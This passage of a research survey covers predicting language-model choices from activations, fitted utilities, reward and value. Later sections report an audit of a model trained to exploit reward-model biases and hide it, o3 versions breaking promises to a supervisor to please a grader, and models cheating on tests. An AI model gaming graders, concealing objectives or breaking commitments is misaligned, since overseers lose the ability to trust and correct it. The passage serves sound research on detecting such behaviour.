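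In the baby Shark example, the tool doesn't fit the request. A probe that detects this mismatch could correctly predict that the model won't call the tool, without reading any decision. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, which makes the outcome even easier to guess. The BFCL set joins two collections that may differ in style. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results don't include a baseline that uses only the text, so we can't tell how much of the probes' success comes from such clues.

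A probe that detects what a task requires may still predict the model's actions poorly. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to read GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each step of longer tasks. The labels recorded whether the step required a tool, regardless of what the model then did. Probes on the raw activations were right 81% to 82% of the time. Tatsat and Shater preferred a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are easier to inspect, but probes on them were right only 71% to 75% of the time.

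When GPT-OSS itself worked through steps that required a tool, it failed to call one 34% of the time. The probe had signalled a need for a tool in about 75% of these failures, almost the same as its 74% rate across all steps that required a tool in the main test. The signal therefore apparently carries little information about whether the model will make a call that it should make. It can still serve Tatsat and Shater's purpose of warning an operator about missed calls, but it doesn't forecast the action. They also removed the ten most important features for GPT-OSS, which reversed the probe's output on four of ten steps. That experiment tested what the probe relies on but didn't test the effect on the model's own action.

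Mendi and Bent did include a text baseline. Before the model had done any reasoning, their probe predicted whether it would speak up only slightly better than that baseline. The result may differ from the one for tool calls because a reader can often see whether a tool fits a request, while deciding when to interrupt takes judgement. Nobody has tested both tasks with the same model and controls.

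Difficulty seems to matter for answers to questions as well. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and could identify its final answer to general multiple-choice questions before the reasoning began, with accuracy well above the 28% chance level. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually. We would expect this if the model recalls easy answers but has to work out hard ones. In a similar test, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) randomised whether "yes" was option A or option B, so that a probe at the last token before the reasoning had to detect the answer's meaning rather than a preference for one letter.

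Questions that a model gets wrong can help show whether a probe is reading the model's choice or just identifying the correct answer. A probe that has only learned to identify the correct answer should predict it even when the model is about to give another. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, applied a probe to activations throughout Qwen3-8B's reasoning about multiple-choice questions. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time. The written reasoning may already have favoured the wrong option at many of those points. But across all questions, at points where the reasoning hadn't yet mentioned any option by letter, the probe was 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter.

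### Steering the choice, and the reasons that follow

To test whether the early signal influences the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before reasoning over requests that led to a tool call and over requests that didn't. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activations before a call − mean activations before no call

Adding a multiple of v should induce calls, and subtracting it should suppress them. They tried this on 100 requests for each combination of model, test set and direction. With the strongest steering they tried, the shares of decisions that flipped were:

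| Model and test set | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, with similar activation sizes, flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the direction. The effect was mostly absent in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call.

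These results don't establish that the model decided before it began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it both while the model processed the request and while it wrote its response. The steering could therefore have worked by pushing the reasoning towards a tool call, token by token. Consistent with this, the strongest steering flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when its reasoning was switched off. A cleaner test would change the activations only at the end of the request, with no steering while the model writes its response.

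When steering induced a call, the model's reasoning usually justified it. In the baby Shark example, the steered model wrote that its tool only adjusts the volume, then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues used two other language models as judges to compare responses with and without steering and sort the changes into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category for 58 induced calls. In 53 of them, the reasoning contained invented support, such as a default value or a wish that the user hadn't expressed. In the other five, the model acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. By contrast, when steering made GLM-Z1-9B drop a call in the BFCL set, its reasoning most often went back and forth between the two actions.

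The written reasoning for an induced call explains the call without mentioning the added vector that caused it. This is a good reason to distrust written reasoning as a complete record. But steering puts the model in an artificial state, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary reasoning justifies a choice the model has already made.

Mendi and Bent approached that question by cutting their model's reasoning short, which changed many of its decisions. Replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so part of the effect came from disrupting the usual format rather than from losing the reasoning itself. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning pulled decisions back towards the original ones. Mendi and Bent describe this effect as modest but statistically reliable, which suggests that the content of the reasoning influences the action without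 fully controlling it.

### Reading the next word instead of the answer

Probing has a different problem once the model is writing. When the model reasons about several candidates, it names them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. If that name is also the final answer, a probe that detects only the next word will appear to detect the decision.

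Han and colleagues used logic puzzles, each with one correct answer among several named candidates, to separate the name a model is about to write from its final answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles when it could write out its reasoning. The researchers took 353 correct responses in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, and read the activations one token before that wrong name. They then trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

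| What the probe predicted | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Name about to appear | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The next name is easier to guess because it is always one of the wrong candidates. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with 86.7% for the next name and 24.0% for the final answer.

They also used the probe to track the final answer through whole responses. Its accuracy was 18%, about chance, sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer. It rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. A researcher who measured only at the peak might report that the model had reached its decision, when the probe could simply be detecting the next word.

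A probe may also miss a decision that the activations encode. To test for this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 32%, so the probe could detect that kind of signal. The model could still encode its answer in some other way that the probe misses.

An exploratory experiment replaced one layer's activations just before a name with those from just before a different name. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. Which candidate the model discussed next seems to have had little effect on its final answer in these puzzles.

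Probes don't always predict the next word better than the final decision. In Han and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment with Qwen3-8B, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by only 23. The model, task, probe and reading points all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so nobody knows which difference explains the contrasting results. An attempt to change them separately failed because the probes for the next name didn't train reliably on the puzzles. The obvious precaution is to train both probes at the same point and report both scores.

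### Outcomes that the request leaves open

Searching for an early decision assumes that one exists. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, checked this by running four reasoning models ten times on each prompt. They looked at six kinds of behaviour, including refusing a harmful request, obeying an instruction hidden in a document, and siding with a user whom most people had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a prompt as unsettled if the ten runs didn't all turn out the same way. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts were unsettled.

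The true figures are probably higher. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs, and the prompt would then count as settled. But a prompt with nine refusals and one acceptance counts as unsettled, even though predicting a refusal would usually be right.

To find out when an outcome becomes settled, Kortukov and colleagues cut each response after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from there. This takes a lot of computation, since ten responses of 50 sentences each would need 5,000 continuations for a single prompt. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B began two responses to the same request with nearly the same words. The model complied in 70% of continuations from the first sentence of the response that opened with "Okay", and in 40% from the first sentence of the one that opened with "Alright". This example is weak evidence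 that small differences in wording have such effects, though they plausibly can. It concerns one prompt, and with ten continuations for each figure, a difference between seven and four could easily be chance.

A model can also produce a different word without any random draw. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) had models always choose the most likely token, and ran them in 12 configurations that varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. Accuracy and answer length still varied between configurations. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 almost eliminated the variation. The cause is the same rounding that produced 80 versions of one answer in Thinking Machines' experiment. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, rounding errors are usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, an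 error can reverse their order, and all the later text may diverge.

If the action depends on such a near tie early in the reasoning, a forecast that is correct on one machine may be wrong on another. The forecaster's best option in that case is to give a probability, as with random sampling.

### Forecasts from partway through the reasoning

Kortukov and colleagues trained probes to predict such probabilities from a middle layer's activations at the end of every sentence. They took the targets from their repeated continuations, so if the model complied in six of ten, the target was 60%. The predicted probability was typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for refusals, hidden instructions and siding with the user, and by about 20 to 30 points for three multiple-choice tests of attitudes such as wealth-seeking.

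The probes identified the more likely behaviour with 64% to 91% accuracy. Some of these figures are less impressive because one behaviour was rare. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose the wealth-seeking option in less than 8% of its answers, so always predicting the opposite would usually be right. The errors in the predicted probabilities are more informative, and the probes' errors were always smaller than those of a rule that predicted the average for each test. But Kortukov and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a predictor that reads only the text written so far. This omission matters more as the reasoning proceeds, because the text reveals more about the decision. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that activations predicted an agent's unauthorised actions weakly just after it learned the deciding fact (AUROC 0.58) and strongly just before it acted (0.94).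 By then, however, they did no better than monitors that read the text.

Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes only on the final answers, where the behaviour is already visible. Researchers often build steering vectors from this kind of data. These probes were much worse at predicting the behaviour from early in the reasoning, and the gap narrowed only towards the end. The features that mark a refusal in progress therefore seem to differ from those that precede one, so an early-warning probe should be trained on early activations labelled with what happened later.

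They then used the forecasts to control the model without editing its activations. At each step the model wrote several candidate sentences, and the program kept the one whose activations gave the highest or lowest forecast for the behaviour. When users were in the wrong, Qwen3-14B normally sided with them 69.8% of the time. Keeping the sentences with the lowest forecast for this behaviour reduced the rate to 33.3%, and keeping those with the highest raised it to 88.0%. The method had less effect on how often the model obeyed hidden instructions, lowering the rate from 79.3% to 72.7%.

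This kind of control usually kept the text coherent, whereas steering the activations of GPT-OSS 20B ruined almost every response in three of the six tests. The control's success shows that the forecasts are useful but gives little evidence about mechanism, because the probe could work by recognising sentences that tend to lead to a refusal, and a good enough text classifier might select the same sentences.

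### Paths the model didn't choose

All of these probes target the action the model will take. A person comparing two routes usually thinks about the rejected one as well, and a language model might do the same. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether Gemma-4-31B-it does. Each problem listed rules that led from two actions, A and B, through several labelled states to rewards, and the model had to answer with the better action. Sion preregistered the test and its criteria, then ran it once on problems that had been kept sealed.

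The probe read the activations just before the answer. Its task was to pick, from six labels, the second state on the path that the model was about to reject. Sion used pairs of problems that had the same best action but different rejected paths, and counted a success only if the probe was right about both problems. Random guessing would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 pairs, while a baseline that received seven simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. The probe beat one of the four baselines that the test required it to beat.

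This failure could mean that the model doesn't represent the rejected path, or that the probe was bad. Later diagnosis pointed to the probe, which couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the problem. Sion improved it by representing each label with the model's activations as it processed that label, and the success rate rose to about 69%. But only two states in each problem were two steps from the start, one on each path. A control that identified the state on the chosen path and then selected the other one succeeded with 82% of pairs, so the improved probe might also have been reading the chosen path rather than the rejected one.

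A third design gave the rejected path two possible continuations and swapped which one led to a reward. Sion arranged the text so that the activations for both labels were identical before and after the swap, so the probe couldn't find the answer from the labels alone. The probe picked the right continuation 52.1% of the time, indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. For the chosen path, it picked the right continuation 75.6% of the time. When the swapped rules came earlier in the text, so that the label activations could reflect them, accuracy on the rejected path rose to 70.3%. Sion treats these last results as exploratory because no sealed test followed.

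The model may not need to represent the rejected path, because it could find the largest reward in the text and trace the rules backward to the action that leads there. Still, a failed probe doesn't rule out a representation that another probe would find.

Sion's most useful contribution is to distinguish three claims that researchers often confuse. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is computed if the model derived it, rather than the probe reconstructing it from traces of the text. It is used if it affects the choice. Sion's experiments tested only the first claim. Researchers would need to follow how the information develops inside the model to test the second, and change the information and see whether the action changes to test the third.

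### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets make all three claims easier to study. The model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first, and it writes several other words before that one. A probe at the line break therefore can't predict the rhyming word just by reading the next word.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) recounts the best-known example of such planning, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers identified a feature for "rabbit" that served as a plan, both controlling the rhyming word and helping to produce a suitable lead-up to it.

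Later work looked for similar plans in models that anyone can download. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line. If the model prepares the rhyme at the line break, a probe there should do better than one at the first word of the new line, even though that word comes closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma-3 family, the line-break probe's advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 points in the 27-billion-parameter model.

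This is evidence that the rhyme is decodable at the line break, but the last word of the first line already narrows down the possible rhymes. A probe might partly be inferring the rhyme from that word instead of detecting the model's choice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looked for planning mechanisms instead and found little planning in the Qwen-3 models when they completed couplets, although those with 8 billion parameters at least matched the vowel sound more than 70% of the time. On its other tasks, the larger Qwen-3 models planned more successfully than the smaller ones.

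Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a feature. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature also tends to be active at the line break after a first line that ends in such a word, but not after the second line, when no rhyme is due. Steering with this feature at the line break can make the model produce that rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for the same group of words, but at the line break it is no more active than it is on words with a different rhyme, and steering there doesn't change how the couplet ends. Llama may choose its rhyme later, or take it directly from the last word of the first line. An observer who could predict and control Gemma's rhymes from the line break would therefore need a different method for Llama.

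## Experiments on learned reward and value inside language models

Knowing a model's learned values could be far more useful for prediction than detecting a planned rhyme, which predicts only one word of one poem. The same values might explain thousands of choices, including some the model hasn't faced yet. Researchers have looked for information about these values in the activations of trained models and in the rewards used to train them.

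### A signal that predicts success

Xu and colleagues trained a value probe, a small two-layer network that reads the activations of one layer of the language model. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the probe's output estimates the chance that the model will solve a mathematics problem. They trained the probe with temporal difference errors, which pushed each estimate toward the estimate one token later and the last estimate toward the actual reward. Information about the outcome therefore spreads backward from the end of a solution to its beginning. They then ranked the layer's units by the size of the probe's weights on them and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well from under 1% of the units as from all of them. Xu and colleagues call the remaining units value neurons, by analogy with brain cells, though each is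 one entry in the layer's list of activations.

The predictions were modestly accurate. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.67 over four models and two tests. The length of the question, which can be measured without looking at the model's internals, scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the probe on both tests. The comparison also used whichever number of units worked best for the probe, which probably makes the probe look slightly better than it is. By the end of a response, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

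The drop in accuracy from 75.2% to 20.3% after zeroing 1% of a layer's units is an average over four layers. Accuracy fell to 37.0% in layer 2 and to 1.2% in layer 5. Xu and colleagues used controls in layer 2 to test whether unusually large activations explain the damage. Zeroing the units that one earlier method selects for their massive activations left accuracy at 76.0%, and the most damaging of the four control methods lowered it to 65.8%. Large activations therefore don't seem to explain all of the damage, at least in that layer.

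Zeroing the value units in layer 2 also hurt performance on three reasoning tests while barely changing it on two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues take this as a hint that the units deal specifically with reward. The difference might instead come from answer length, because a long solution gives a damaged network many chances to go wrong, while a factual answer is usually only a few words.

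Some of this signal was present before reward training. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. Their overlap figures imply that about 44% of the top 1% of units were the same before and after training, compared with 1% expected by chance. A value signal of this kind therefore reflects more than the reward used to train the model.

A second probe predicted reward prediction errors, meaning how much each paragraph of a solution raised or lowered the chance of success. It relied on units that Xu and colleagues call "dopamine neurons." Even among paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, the correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged only 0.28 across layers. Still, when the model wrote four versions of each paragraph and a program kept the one that the best layer's probe scored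 highest, accuracy averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random.

### Why predicting success differs from choosing by value

A model can estimate its own success without using that estimate to choose actions. The value function V(s) is a single number for the whole situation, so it can indicate that a problem is hard but doesn't rank the possible next steps. The softmax rule depends only on the differences between the actions' values, so an observer who could read only V(s), even perfectly, would learn nothing about which action comes next.

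In the experiment with four paragraphs, an outside program chose among them. The model had written all four, including the worse ones, so any information it carried about their prospects had not stopped it from writing them. The ablation results are also inconclusive. They suggest that the model needs certain units to reason well, but that could be true of units that never compare two options.

A direct test would raise the apparent value of one option and check whether the model then picks it. Researchers first need to know what the model prefers.

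### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured preferences by asking. This avoids the need for inverse reinforcement learning, since a language model can simply answer questions about which of two outcomes it would prefer. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and put pairs of them to 23 models in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that fitted the answers as well as possible under the rule

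P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 50% and 1 to 84%. The rule closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model that developers use to train reward models, except that it lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Linear probes could estimate an outcome's utility from the activations it produced, and in larger models these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. A forecaster who predicted that the largest models would name the option with the highest fitted utility would have been right just over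 60% of the time, much more often than by guessing at random.

The best-known results are exchange rates between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility a model assigned to saving N lives in each country, then looked for the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. For GPT-4o, the fitted curves implied that saving one Japanese life had about the same utility as saving ten American lives.

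These rates are much more fragile than the rankings. If two curves have the same slope a, the rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), which magnifies small differences in utility. Suppose a is 0.1, the variances of the two outcomes add to 1, and the utility of some number of Japanese lives is 0.23 higher than that of the same number of American lives. The model picks the Japanese lives 59% of the time, and the exchange rate is 10. If the difference shrinks to 0.14, the model still picks them 56% of the time, but the rate drops to about 4.

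### Whether the utilities carry over

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities survived translation, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the task in which the choice arises. Five models made choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The broad ordering of types of outcome stayed the same, but rankings within the more subjective types changed, and exchange rates typically shifted by a factor of 2.47. Rephrasing the question had much less effect.

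Other work finds that wording alone can matter. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking moral questions in several phrasings exposes contradictions that a single phrasing would miss. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's expressed values as a distribution instead of a fixed point, because its answers vary when the same question is repeated. The utilities can still be useful. Trhlik and colleagues found that the shifts between tasks were systematic, so a forecaster could measure utilities in the setting where the model will work. But a forecaster who measures them with bare questions and applies them elsewhere may get the details badly wrong.

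A utility should also help predict choices between new outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from much less to much more attractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A consistent chooser should never pick an outcome less often after it improves. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the comparisons when it answered at once, and in 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. These figures exaggerate how erratic the models are, because even a dip from 50% to 48% anywhere in the series counts as a failure. Still, a utility that fits a fixed list of outcomes well won't necessarily predict choices well when those outcomes are varied.

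Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferred outcomes motivate a model. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if their entry won. The model ranked this outcome high in one version and low in the other. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the entries written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

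The models were able to do better work, since adding a plea to try hard produced entries that the judges preferred 76.8% of the time. They also responded to the sponsor, as entries written for a plainly harmful cause beat entries with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The utilities therefore summarize very well how a model answers one kind of question, but in this experiment they didn't help predict how good its work would be.

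### Changing a choice through a value signal

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave models two tasks at a time and let them choose which to carry out, so each choice was an action and not just an opinion. They fitted a utility for each task to these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the task's description. On tasks the probe had never seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. A similar probe on a separate network that encodes the content of text did worse, so the tasks' topics alone don't explain the result.

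They then steered Gemma while it read a pair of tasks, adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The vector was at most 6% of the typical size of the activations. Across the range of steering strengths, the rate at which Gemma picked the steered task went from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is much stronger evidence of choosing by value than the ablation experiments provide, because steering changed the difference between the two options and Gemma's choice changed with it.

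The signal depends on the character that the model is playing. Under a prompt that made Gemma play an evil character, the probe rated harmful tasks above benign ones, reversing its usual order. Steering with the same vector worked on all six other characters tested, moving choices from about 5% to 95% on average. Prediction transferred less well. The probe's scores correlated with the evil character's actual preferences at only 0.24, though this was still better than assuming that the character shares the default assistant's preferences, which gave −0.15. A forecaster therefore has to take the probe's readings in the conversation being predicted, since readings from the default assistant may not apply after a prompt has changed the character.

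### Knowing the reward without knowing the goal

Developers know the reward they used in training, but they can't always predict an agent's decisions from it. In one video game, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right, and it still did so when researchers moved the coin. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

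In the training levels, running right and seeking the coin earned exactly the same reward, so the reward didn't favour either. The delivery robot posed a similar problem, but in this case the observer can't tell what the agent will do when the coin moves even though, unlike with the robot, the observer knows the reward exactly.

Alex Turner drew a more general conclusion in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Many researchers expected that a sufficiently capable agent would come to want reward itself, and would seize control of whatever delivers it. Turner thought this misunderstood what reward does in training. In the simplest policy gradient method, the change to the weights after an action a is

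η × reward × ∇ log P(a)

where ∇ log P(a) is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. Reward sets the size and sign of the change. It isn't one of the policy's inputs, and the policy needs no representation of it.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Thoughts about the button are not strengthened if they played no part in the action. The robot may later work out what the button does and still have no reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead of tidying.

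Turner answered the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, for example, training that favours reaching the goal also favours reaching red things. Evolution likewise selected people for having descendants, but most people don't organise their lives around having them.

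Under the test the essay proposes, an agent optimises reward if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts that Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, disagreed with Turner's essay and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. MuZero is a plausible example, since its search adds up predicted rewards and values before every move. Turner's essay allows for some exceptions, including value iteration, which updates the value of every possible state until a large reward anywhere has affected the choices everywhere. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to policy gradient methods without a model of the world. Part of the dispute is therefore about which algorithms people have in mind, and the essay's argument applies most directly to methods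 like those that train many chatbots.

Unlike the robot, which starts out with no idea of reward, a language model has read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about what a grader wants and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner described the same process in people, using the example of a diner who becomes more motivated by reward by thinking about how rewarding a pizza will be. Turner acknowledged that the essay did not analyse agents that begin as language models.

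### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. One of these, described in *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. Marks and co-authors then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit other biases that appeared only in the documents. It had apparently learned something general, roughly to do whatever reward models score highly, and used its beliefs about reward models to determine what that was.

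Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data. They used sparse autoencoders to look for relevant features, searched the data for suspicious material, and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tested an open copy of the experiment, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and found that the model admitted to exploiting the biases 0% of the time, so conversation is a poor way to find them. *Diff Mining* compared the scores that the copy and the original Llama give to possible next tokens. The words that stood out, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in another bias), pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. An investigator can use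 these words to choose which topics to examine, but not to predict what the model will do on those topics.

The model's beliefs about reward models predicted, in some detail, that it would put chocolate in inappropriate recipes. The scores of a real reward model would not have predicted this, because the biases were fictional. An investigator who discovers such beliefs can forecast behaviour in untested situations. However, the experimenters had planted one distinct objective and documented it at length in the training data, and goals that arise by accident may leave much fainter traces.

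### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, turned this idea into a measurement. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader that scores the model's work prefers a certain feature f, and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is

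gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other party prefers it

The gap should be negative for a model that serves users and positive for one that serves the grader. The second party is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users share it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the gap correctly showed which party each model served.

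They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
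|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. Across 14 programming tests that concerned only coding style, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

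Training with rewards that a model can exploit seems to strengthen the tendency. The average gap was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests, and 33 in the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed far less. Cheating alone doesn't imply that a model is thinking about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, points out that a model could learn a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped without ever considering who is scoring it.

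The o3 results weaken the view that reward is irrelevant to what trained models pursue, but they don't meet Turner's test. A model that breaks its promise both finishes the task and gets the reward, so it never has to choose between the two. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, a stray block of text indicated that the grader rewards even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Their definition also includes models that please graders for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

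Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* groups them as motives centred on performing well in training and evaluation, and describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent. These motives could lead to the same actions when a grader is present and different ones when it is absent, so they are hard to tell apart by observation.

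Even the full record of rewarded actions may not determine what a model learns. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding a model for open cheating also made it misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers could partly prevent this by changing the training prompts to permit or request the cheating. The model could then earn the same reward for the same action, but it learned that people wanted the action.

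Inspecting activations could help tell such cases apart. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned, so the model was using that representation.

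### Forecasting a change of character from training data

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025, can help forecast a model's behavior without a reward or a theory of the model's goals. Each vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an automated procedure that can find a vector from a plain description of the trait. The procedure has the model answer questions with and without the trait, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. Developers can monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along this direction, or suppress it by steering them the opposite way.

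The forecast concerns what will happen if developers train the model on a particular set of texts. For each training example they compute

projection difference = (h_example − h_own) · v

where v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, h_example holds the model's average activations on the example's reply, and h_own holds those on the reply the model would have written itself. If an example scores 3.0 on flattery and the model's own reply scores 1.2, the difference is 1.8, and training on many such examples will probably make the model more flattering. Developers can remove the worst examples before training begins. This can catch examples that look harmless to a language model that screens the text.

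Developers can also leave the data unchanged and add the persona vector for flattery to the model's activations during training. The model can then fit flattering examples without shifting its weights toward flattery. When developers remove the vector after training, the model should be less flattering than it would otherwise have become.

The method predicts a general tendency rather than individual choices, and only for traits that someone thought to describe. It is also better suited to training on outside text than to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own training examples. When reinforcement learning begins, those examples match the model's usual replies, so the average difference between the two is about zero. A forecaster would have to compare high-reward replies with low-reward ones, and would need the reward model, or whatever else assigns the reward, to tell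 them apart.

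## Recording and stimulating the brains of animals and people

Neuroscientists looked for learned values in brains long before anyone probed a language model for them. They can record only a small fraction of an animal's brain cells, but in some experiments they have predicted individual choices very well.

### Dopamine and the learning of value

Dopamine is a chemical that certain cells deep in the brain release onto many other areas. Wolfram Schultz recorded from these cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. The cells fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal always came before the juice, they fired in response to the signal and no longer to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

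In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that a temporal difference error behaves in just this way. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the signal comes at unpredictable times, so that the value just before it is 0:

| Event | Reward | New value | Old value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
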